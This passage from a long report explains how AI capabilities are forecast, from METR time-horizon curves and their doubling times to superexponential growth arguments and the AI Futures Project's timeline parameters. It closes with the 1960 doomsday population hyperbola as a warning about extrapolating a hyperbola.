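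Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Almost no models had scored well on them yet, so most of the data lay on the flat lower part of the sigmoid. They think their fit probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would expect high scores too late.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

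In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent" abilities, where smaller language models score near chance on a task and larger ones suddenly do well. If abilities really appear this way, researchers can't foresee them by testing smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If tokens are independent and a model's accuracy on each one rises steadily from 50% to 60, 70, 80 and 90%, its score rises from 3% to 8, 17, 33 and 59%. A plot of whole-answer scores therefore curves sharply upward even though accuracy per token rises in a straight line.

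The choice of metric explains some jumps but not all. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs stayed abrupt. A smoother metric doesn't make the danger itself more gradual. If an attack succeeds only when all five of its steps succeed, its success rate follows the steep curve. The smooth metric is a useful early warning if someone has measured it and knows how many steps the attack needs.

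### From loss to task scores

Many researchers have tried to predict task scores directly from loss, because models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to score about the same. In the simplest case the score is a straight line once the forecaster has transformed the loss, for example

$$y=a\,e^{cL}+b$$

where $y$ is the score, $L$ is the loss on a held-out text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted for each task. A forecaster can fit this to small models and extend it to large ones, if the form holds.

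Lourie and colleagues sorted 46 tasks by the shape of their curves, using a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues that had trained models of various sizes on several public datasets. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, came close to a straight line after the transformation. On the others, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction, were too noisy, had no visible trend, or showed a "breakthrough" that a sigmoid described better. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another reader of the same plots might get a somewhat different percentage. The result also isn't evidence against sigmoids in general, since the breakthrough tasks were excluded from the 18 because their curves looked like sigmoids.

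The trends also changed with seemingly minor choices, such as which text was used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using a reading-comprehension test called CoQA. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. The test scores were the same in both cases. This is a particular concern for the 2026 loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic, because each is based on the company's own code.

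They then looked at ten tasks that a second research group had also used. On a test of common-sense questions, scores changed direction in one group's data and followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's data had no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses; a trend was visible in the wider range. Most of these models were small, and the paper acknowledges that better methods may eventually make such forecasts reliable.

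### Replacing the formula with a learned predictor

If no single formula fits every task, forecasters can instead train a model to predict scores. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* with NeuNeu, a small neural network that predicts how a language model's scores will develop during training. They used 144 public training runs across six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes as input the model's scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 individual tokens. It outputs five points of a probability distribution for a later score.

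The main comparison was with a logistic law fitted separately to each task:

$$y=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

Here $b$ sets the baseline, $a$ the height of the curve, $k$ its steepness and $L_0$ the loss at its midpoint. NeuNeu predicted the rest of each new training run from the first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the logistic laws, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws the true future loss. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual scores. On model families unlike those in the training data, the logistic laws and broken power laws had errors about four times as large as on familiar families.

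The result is weaker evidence against formulas than it first appears, because NeuNeu had early scores from the run it was predicting, while the logistic laws had the future loss but not those scores. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of the network that used only early scores and no losses, and it beat the logistic law on nine of the ten tasks in a standard group. Much of NeuNeu's advantage therefore seems to come from information about how a particular model is doing on a particular task. Adding the average loss to this version made its forecasts worse on eight of the ten tasks. Averaging hides which tokens a model has learned to predict, and the full NeuNeu, which takes in information on each token, did best on nine of the ten.

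The method's short range limits its use for forecasting hazardous capabilities. Going from 20% of a training run to the end multiplies compute by at most five, and the largest model tested had 12 billion parameters. The method also needs early scores from the model being forecast, so developers can use it for warning partway through a training run, but governments can't use it to predict what models will do in three years.

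### Does the link have to be a sigmoid?

A simpler link is a straight line cut off at the floor and the ceiling:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\text{clip}\bigl(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b),[0,1]\bigr)$$

Ho and colleagues refitted their whole capability index with this clipped line in place of the sigmoid. Both versions have 253 free parameters, and they performed almost identically. The clipped line had an $R^2$ of 0.868 and the sigmoid 0.864, while AIC and BIC, two standard scores for comparing models, were slightly better for the sigmoid. The two versions also did about equally well in cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

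It is reassuring that the index's estimates don't depend on the choice between the two links, because the data can't show which is right. Both links are nearly straight in the middle of a benchmark's score range, and the index combines benchmarks of different difficulty, so most models score in the middle range on at least some of them.

The choice of link matters much more with a single benchmark. In the worked example, scores of 2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40 and 58% imply steady progress under a sigmoid link, but under a clipped line they imply that progress sped up about ninefold, from two points a quarter to eighteen. A forecaster who sees acceleration in one benchmark's raw scores should first check whether it also appears on the logit scale.

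Either link also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. That works fairly well on average, but Ho and colleagues found systematic errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If a developer has trained directly for a hazardous ability, a forecast based on a general index could therefore predict it too late. Two-step forecasts of agent benchmarks, which predict ability first and then convert it into a score, carry the same risk.

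### METR's success curve

METR applies a logistic link to individual tasks. For an AI with a 50% horizon of $h$, the probability of success on a task that takes a human time $t$ is

$$p=\sigma\bigl(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\bigr)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The slope $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the odds of success, $p/(1-p)=(h/t)^{\beta}$, and solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate:

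$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $p=0.5$ the fraction is 1, so the 50% horizon is $h$. At $p=0.8$ the fraction is $0.2/0.8$, so the 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. This is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta=1$ and a sixteenth when $\beta=0.5$.

If $\beta$ stays constant while $h$ grows exponentially, the 80% horizon reaches any threshold $2/\beta$ doubling times after the 50% horizon does. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6 and a gap of 3.3 doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, a forecaster who required 80% reliability would date the crossing 13 months later than one who required 50%. If $\beta$ were 1, the gap would be eight months.

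Other curves can pass through the same 50% point. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) contrasts METR's logistic with exponential decay, which has one parameter fewer per model. If an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, its success rate is $p=2^{-t/h}$. Here are three curves for an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

| Success curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 120-hour task |
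|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, $\beta=0.6$ | 71 minutes | 20 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic, $\beta=1$ | 3 hours | 7 minutes | 9% |
| Exponential decay | 3 hours 52 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.1% |

The last column matters most for misuse, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. For a project that would take a skilled person three working weeks, the curves put the AI's chance of success between one in a thousand and one in five. METR's tests can't show which curve is right, because none of the tasks takes a human more than 30 hours. The 99% column matters to anyone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would be highly sensitive to the method and to faulty tasks.

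An AI with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the AIs, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Repeating an attempt therefore helps an attacker less than the 50% figure suggests. Ten independent tries at 50% would almost certainly include a success, but GPT-5 might well have kept failing on a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks.

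### Other curves through the same results

By early 2026, the best models were solving most of METR's tasks, and time horizon estimates had become more sensitive to the choice of curve. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), a March 2026 note by Alexander Barry, examines this problem. Earlier that month, METR had fixed a mistake that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

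The correction didn't remove a related weakness of the logistic curve. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the curve predicts that an AI will fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts. Real AIs fail trivial tasks more often than that. The curve can fit these failures only with a shallower slope, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry demonstrated the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

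Barry then tried about ten alternatives. One capped success at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task would not distort the rest of the curve. Others used sigmoids with thicker tails, or a survival curve that treats failure as an event that happens at some point during the task. Several took local averages of the success rate instead of fitting a fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Estimates for earlier models generally changed less, because their horizons were further from the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

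These changes have a modest effect on dates. Cutting every horizon by 35% delays a crossing by 0.62 of a doubling time, or two and a half months if horizons double every four months. Doubling every 80% horizon brings the crossing forward by one doubling time. The alternatives also change the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so 50% horizons appear to grow a little more slowly and 80% horizons a little faster.

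#### One slope for every AI

To find out which curves predict best, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each AI's results on it from the other tasks. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all the AIs had the lowest error on both measures. METR's usual method estimates a separate slope for each AI, which apparently captures more noise than real difference. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures, and the shared slope did best on 11.

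If all AIs share the same slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for each of them. The two trends then have the same doubling time, so a separate forecast of the 80% trend adds no information. The claim that AIs are becoming more reliable relative to their 50% horizon requires evidence that their slopes differ, and these tests provided little.

A more flexible approach also worked better when the AIs shared a curve. METR had tried fitting a separate free-form curve for each AI, which did not improve on the simple logistic. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated one free-form relation between human time and difficulty and used it for all 26 AIs. Their central estimates beat the common-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these AIs' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The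 fits were nearly identical for the strongest AIs.

#### Noise in the human times

Some of the disagreement between curves may come from errors in the task lengths. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest tasks are the most likely to be overestimated, because an unusually slow attempt can put a task at the top of the list. Barry estimated the effect by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 38 minutes with the usual logistic, 7 hours 51 minutes with the common slope, and 6 hours 49 minutes with the survival curve. The correction brought the curves much closer together, though Barry warns that it is very uncertain.

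The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of curve. When METR used only its private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, a bigger change than any reasonable alternative curve produced.

#### A different definition of the horizon

Changing the definition of the time horizon can alter its growth rate as well as its level. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the task length at which an AI's success curve crosses the human one, so the AI is more reliable than people on shorter tasks. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

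The algebra gives a reason for caution. If both curves are logistic, with horizons $h_A$ and $h_H$ and slopes $\beta_A$ and $\beta_H$, they cross where

$$\ln t=\frac{\beta_A\ln h_A-\beta_H\ln h_H}{\beta_A-\beta_H}$$

As the slopes become similar, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing can move to an extremely long task, even if the AI has barely improved. In the discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the proposal's author accepted that the estimates are quite sensitive to the human results. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes. The author added that the predicted date for reaching human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

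### Does the logistic curve create the exponential trend?

In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), the pseudonymous writer shash42 argued that METR's exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic fit. To support this, shash42 reconstructed the chart using only each AI's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7, with no data on which tasks each AI had solved. The reconstruction produced the same straight line in log horizon.

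A commenter who works at METR, speaking personally, replied that the logistic is only one of many curves that fit. The commenter replaced it with a straight line in log task length and still got an exponential trend, with much larger error bars. Another commenter had already estimated success separately at each task length from nearby tasks, without a formula, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. After seeing this, shash42 wrote, "I think I'm updating toward the logistic fit not mattering."

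The METR employee offered a better explanation of the reconstruction. The tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, AIs find longer tasks harder, and overall accuracy has risen at a roughly linear rate. Imagine an AI that solves every task up to length $h$ and none beyond it. If the tasks are evenly spaced on a log scale from $t_{\min}$ to $t_{\max}$, its accuracy $a$ determines its horizon:

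$$h=t_{\min}\left(\frac{t_{\max}}{t_{\min}}\right)^{a}$$

As a crude rule, each six-point gain in accuracy on tasks from one second to 30 hours doubles the time horizon. According to another commenter, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Opus 4.5 75%. From these scores, the rule gives Opus 4.5 a horizon 1.8 times that of GPT-5 and 2.8 times that of o3. These ratios are close to METR's, which the commenter put at about two and three.

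Accuracy and horizon give much the same information, as shash42 found, but the trend isn't true by definition. If accuracy had stayed at 70% for a year, the horizon would have stayed flat too. The even spacing of the tasks doesn't create the trend either. Adding many more tasks above ten hours would lower every AI's accuracy without changing the length at which each one starts to fail.

Nguyen and Fithian's most detailed model gives each AI an ability score in logits and lets difficulty rise with human time in whatever way fits best. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$), so they show the same steady climb. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may be a better record of ability than of time horizons in the strict sense, because human time and difficulty don't rise together everywhere.

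shash42 also criticizes METR's task set, with more justification. The best AIs of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had just 14 tasks of that length, many of them cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems whose topics were public. A developer that trained heavily on such problems could raise its model's horizon without improving it as much on other tasks, perhaps unintentionally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all the tasks of two to four hours, of which there were apparently only six. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of about three and a half doublings.

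## Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

METR's success curve gives a time horizon for one AI at a time. How quickly horizons grow from one AI to the next depends on how fast ability rises and on how much harder tasks become as they get longer. Let $f(x)$ be the difficulty of a task whose length has the natural logarithm $x$, and let $v$ be the speed at which the best AIs' ability rises, on the same scale as difficulty. The 50% horizon $H$ is the length at which ability equals difficulty, so

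$$\text{doubling time}=\frac{f'(\ln H)\,\ln 2}{v}$$

where $f'$ is the difficulty added by each extra unit of log length. The doubling time stays constant if ability rises steadily and every doubling of length adds the same difficulty. It shrinks, which makes growth superexponential, if ability starts to rise faster or if longer tasks stop adding much difficulty.

### What could keep the doubling time constant

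Suppose an AI has the same probability $P$ of a fatal mistake at each step of a task, which gives the exponential-decay success curve. Its 50% horizon is about $0.69/P$ steps. A failure rate of 2% per step gives a horizon of 34 steps, and 1% gives 69. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, so horizons double at regular intervals if developers cut the failure rate by the same fraction every month.

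If the failure rate falls as a power of training data or compute, developers might keep time horizons growing exponentially, but only while they increase those inputs exponentially. If inputs grow fourfold a year, a seven-month doubling time means the horizon rises as the 0.86 power of the inputs. If input growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to two years.

### What could shorten it

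As tasks get longer, further increases in length may require fewer new skills. An AI that can do one-minute tasks still has to learn to plan, debug and keep track of a large program before it can do a day's work, but going from a one-year project to a two-year project may require little new learning. If so, $f'$ gets smaller as tasks get longer.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimated curve of difficulty against task length is close to a straight line at the long end. But METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, so they can't show whether the curve flattens for tasks that take months. The curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which suggests that horizons should pass quickly through that range even if ability rises steadily. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the best models reached about an hour in early 2025. Some of the fast growth over those two years may therefore come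 from this flat stretch, though it can't explain fast growth since then.

The other possibility is that AI speeds up AI research, which raises $v$. Growth becomes superexponential only if the speed-up keeps growing. The table shows how many months a given number of doublings would take if the first one took four months.

| What happens after the first doubling | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 30 doublings |
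|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling still takes 4 months | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| A single speed-up cuts every later doubling to 3.6 months | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| Each doubling adds a tenth of the original speed | 29 | 45 | 57 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 26 | 35 | 38 |

A single speed-up produces another exponential with a shorter doubling time. Adding a fixed amount of speed at each doubling produces superexponential growth, but the horizon never becomes infinite because the total time for the doublings has no upper limit. Only the last row is hyperbolic, with infinitely many doublings in 40 months. Yet it reaches its tenth doubling, a thousandfold increase in the horizon, less than three months before the row above does. A forecaster could therefore watch AI-driven acceleration for years without learning whether the horizon will become infinite at a finite date.

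### METR's estimates, from seven months to 3.6

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, METR, March 2025) introduced the measure. It doubled about every seven months in their data on the best models from 2019 to early 2025.

By August, growth looked somewhat faster, though there had been no very large jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought much larger reinforcement-learning runs might have produced an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

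In January 2026, METR revised its task suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also moved to new testing software, which had a relatively small effect. These are the doubling times, in days, with 95% intervals where METR gave them:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
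| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The figures in the top row are identical partly because METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models, none from before 2023. The long trend on the revised tasks therefore still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The revision made growth since 2023 look faster, because it lowered older horizons and raised newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak evidence that the estimate is stable, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs.

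The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting date than on the change of tasks. On the revised suite, moving the starting date from 2019 to 2024 cuts the estimate by more than half. If the doubling time were constant, the estimate should be roughly the same for any starting date, so a single exponential since 2019 looks doubtful. Either a steadily shrinking doubling time or a single speed-up around 2024 would produce the pattern in the table, and formal tests are needed to tell them apart.

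#### Errors that could change the slope

Errors in task lengths change the estimated doubling time if they grow with task length, but not if every length is off by the same factor. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks, and its lead author reports a colleague's warning that a systematic error in the estimates for those tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 64 times GPT-4o's, or six doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two and the short ones not at all, the error would account for one of those doublings.

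Horizon growth could instead be underestimated. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, and their faster times would make those tasks look too short. METR has not published the data on individual engineers needed to test this.

#### The tasks run out

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours, up from a little over five. These point estimates imply a doubling time of about two months, but their 95% intervals overlap widely. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and the interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.8 to 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

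In the autumn, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks and reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Most of the fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 had happened by January 2026. At that point, the latest nine months of data implied a doubling every 3.5 months, and METR's fit to models since 2024 gave 89 days, or 2.9 months. The November figure is no shorter than either, so it doesn't show that the doubling time kept shrinking after January, but it doesn't rule out a gradual decline. If the doubling time had been 3.5 months in January and each later doubling had taken 10% less, the average until November would have been about 3.2 months. Estimates from two different task suites can't reliably distinguish that from 3.6.

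#### Growth outside the benchmark

Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter, and may grow more slowly, than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For 1 September 2026, an extrapolation based on ECI scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimates from the companies' data are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

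Some of the gap comes from converting ECI scores into horizons. The conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success in September, but Kinniment and colleagues measured at most 27 hours at 50% success in November, and an 80% horizon is usually several times shorter than a 50% one. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

If the gap were a constant factor of 133, it would delay a threshold crossing by seven doublings, or about 25 months at the current pace. Slower growth on real work would be a more serious problem for forecasters, because the delay would then increase with the distance to the threshold. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish that growth is slower.

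### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

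*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concluded that AI's share of the acceleration is a speed-up of about 1.7 times. That put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of rapid self-improvement. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI for research.

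A faster-than-exponential forecast requires the speed-up to compound. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR estimated the speed-up at only one time, so its figure would also fit a single jump to a faster exponential. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This makes compounding more plausible, but a bottleneck could still appear at ten times the old pace that is not visible at twice that pace.

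The shape of the curve also determines whether AI progress ever crosses one of the safety thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra explains that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. A constant rate of progress would never cross this threshold, however capable the models became. Anthropic has told investors that it may imminently meet the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has.

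### When would the horizon reach a working month?

If the horizon is one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches a working month of 167 hours in mid-2029. That takes $\log_2 167=7.4$ doublings, or 52 months.

Now let each doubling take a fraction $r$ of the time the previous one took, starting with a doubling time of $\tau$. Then $n$ doublings take

$$T_n=\tau\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

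With $\tau=7$ months and $r=0.9$, the horizon reaches 167 hours after 38 months, in spring 2028. As $n$ grows, $r^n$ approaches zero and the total time approaches $\tau/(1-r)$, or 70 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in early 2031.

Both curves were already too low by November 2026. The constant doubling time gives 7 hours for that month and the shrinking one gives 9, while METR measured up to 27. Over those 20 months, choosing too long a first doubling time was a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong shape. Restarting at 27 hours in November 2026, with a first doubling of 3.6 months, gives these dates:

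| Horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | September 2027 | August 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | October 2028 | April 2028 |
| 80,000 hours (a 40-year career) | May 2030 | December 2028 |
| Infinite | never | November 2029 |

The two forms give dates less than a month apart for the nearest threshold and 16 months apart for the 40-year career. A forecaster concerned with a working month should therefore spend more effort estimating the current doubling time than predicting how it will change. For a much longer horizon, that change matters at least as much.

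### The AI Futures Project's parameter $d$

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model represents this change with a parameter $d$, the ratio of each doubling's difficulty to that of the one before. The model measures difficulty in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If one doubling of the horizon needs a tenfold increase in effective compute and $d$ is 0.9, the next needs an increase of $10^{0.9}$, or about eightfold. A $d$ of 1 means exponential growth, a lower $d$ means superexponential growth, and a higher $d$ means growth slower than exponential.

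These descriptions refer to how horizons grow with effective compute, not over time. Horizons can still grow superexponentially over time with $d=1$ if AI-driven research makes effective compute grow faster, and they can grow exponentially for a while with $d=0.92$ if the growth of compute slows. In the equation at the start of this section, $d$ corresponds to $f'$, and research feedback acts through $v$. A forecaster who estimates $d$ from an acceleration over time and then adds research feedback may count the same acceleration twice.

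The effective compute needed to reach a given horizon depends strongly on $d$. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon requires one unit of increase in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Ten doublings then require 10 units if $d=1$, 7.1 if $d=0.92$ and 5.4 if $d=0.85$. Reaching an infinite horizon requires 12.5 units if $d=0.92$ and 6.7 if $d=0.85$, but no finite increase is enough if $d=1$.

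The effect on dates can be large. With the default settings of the version released around the end of 2025, changing $d$ from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With parameters chosen to resemble *AI 2027*, changing it from 0.85 to 1 moves the forecast from December 2027 to November 2034. METR's lead author gave a range of 2028 to 2050 around the same time, but for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using the AI for coding.

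The group soon changed the inputs in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at a four-month doubling time. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

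The method also changed in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two serious weaknesses of the original model: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. The update adds two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The dates of July 2034 and "after 2045" therefore come from the first version of the model, not the one the group was using by late 2026.

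Coding uplift, the group's preferred method, avoids having to choose a horizon for the Automated Coder, but it still needs a functional form. The forecast extrapolates the doubling time of uplift minus one, assuming that this quantity grows exponentially, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5.

### The infinite-horizon argument

The main argument for setting $d$ below 1 is that horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if artificial general intelligence (AGI) ever arrives. An AGI that could do anything people can do would succeed at tasks of every length with a probability above, say, 80%, so its 80% horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date. METR's lead author calls this a good argument, but it is weaker than it looks because each premise needs an assumption about errors or about how the scale works.

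If an AI makes an irreparable mistake once in every 10,000 hours' worth of human work, its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is $e^{-t/10{,}000}$, which gives an 80% horizon of 2,231 hours. If such mistakes were ten times rarer, the horizon would be 22,310 hours, which is still finite. For the horizon to be infinite, the expected number of irreparable mistakes has to stay below 0.22 however long the task is.

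An AI that tested its work and repaired its mistakes could come much closer to an 80% success rate on tasks of every length. People finish projects lasting years this way. But they also abandon or botch many long projects, so an AI could match them without reaching that rate at every length. METR's human times don't reflect these failures because METR calculates them only from successful attempts.

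#### Lack of skill or careless slips

METR's longer tasks are harder and have more steps. In one three-second task, the AI has to identify which of four files is a shell script. In an eight-hour task, it has to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a program for testing trading strategies 30 times as fast. An AI may fail the longer task because it doesn't know how to write such code or because it makes a mistake along the way.

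The infinite-horizon argument is stronger if AIs fail at long projects because they lack skills than if they fail because of slips. Once an AI has learned the last skills that long projects need, it might soon be able to do projects of almost any length. If slips are the main obstacle, the horizon grows only as fast as slips become rarer, so it could keep growing exponentially indefinitely.

METR's results give some support to the view that models fail at tasks because they lack skill rather than because they make random slips. Repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail, whereas random slips would produce more mixed results. The evidence covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and slips could become the main obstacle in projects that take months.

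#### A scale that runs out

Very long horizons may also have no clear meaning. METR's lead author points out that all the tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR cannot tell from its data which meaning applies, because none of its tasks involve repeated interaction with a person.

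A forecaster also can't lengthen the scale by stringing short tasks together. According to METR, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task has to be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily divide, and few of those take longer than a career. An AI that could do all such tasks would reach the end of the scale at a finite task length. In the table above, plain exponential growth reaches 80,000 hours in May 2030. AGI is therefore compatible with a constant doubling time across the whole measurable range.

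Even if all the premises hold, they imply only that growth becomes superexponential *eventually*. Horizons could double every 3.6 months until shortly before AGI and then shoot up. The argument gives no reason to prefer a $d$ of 0.92 to one of 0.99 today.

### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

Forecasters have trusted a hyperbola before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They fitted estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years with

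$$N=\frac{179\text{ billion}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

where $t$ is the year. The denominator reaches zero on the date in the title, when the formula gives an infinite population. When that Friday came, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

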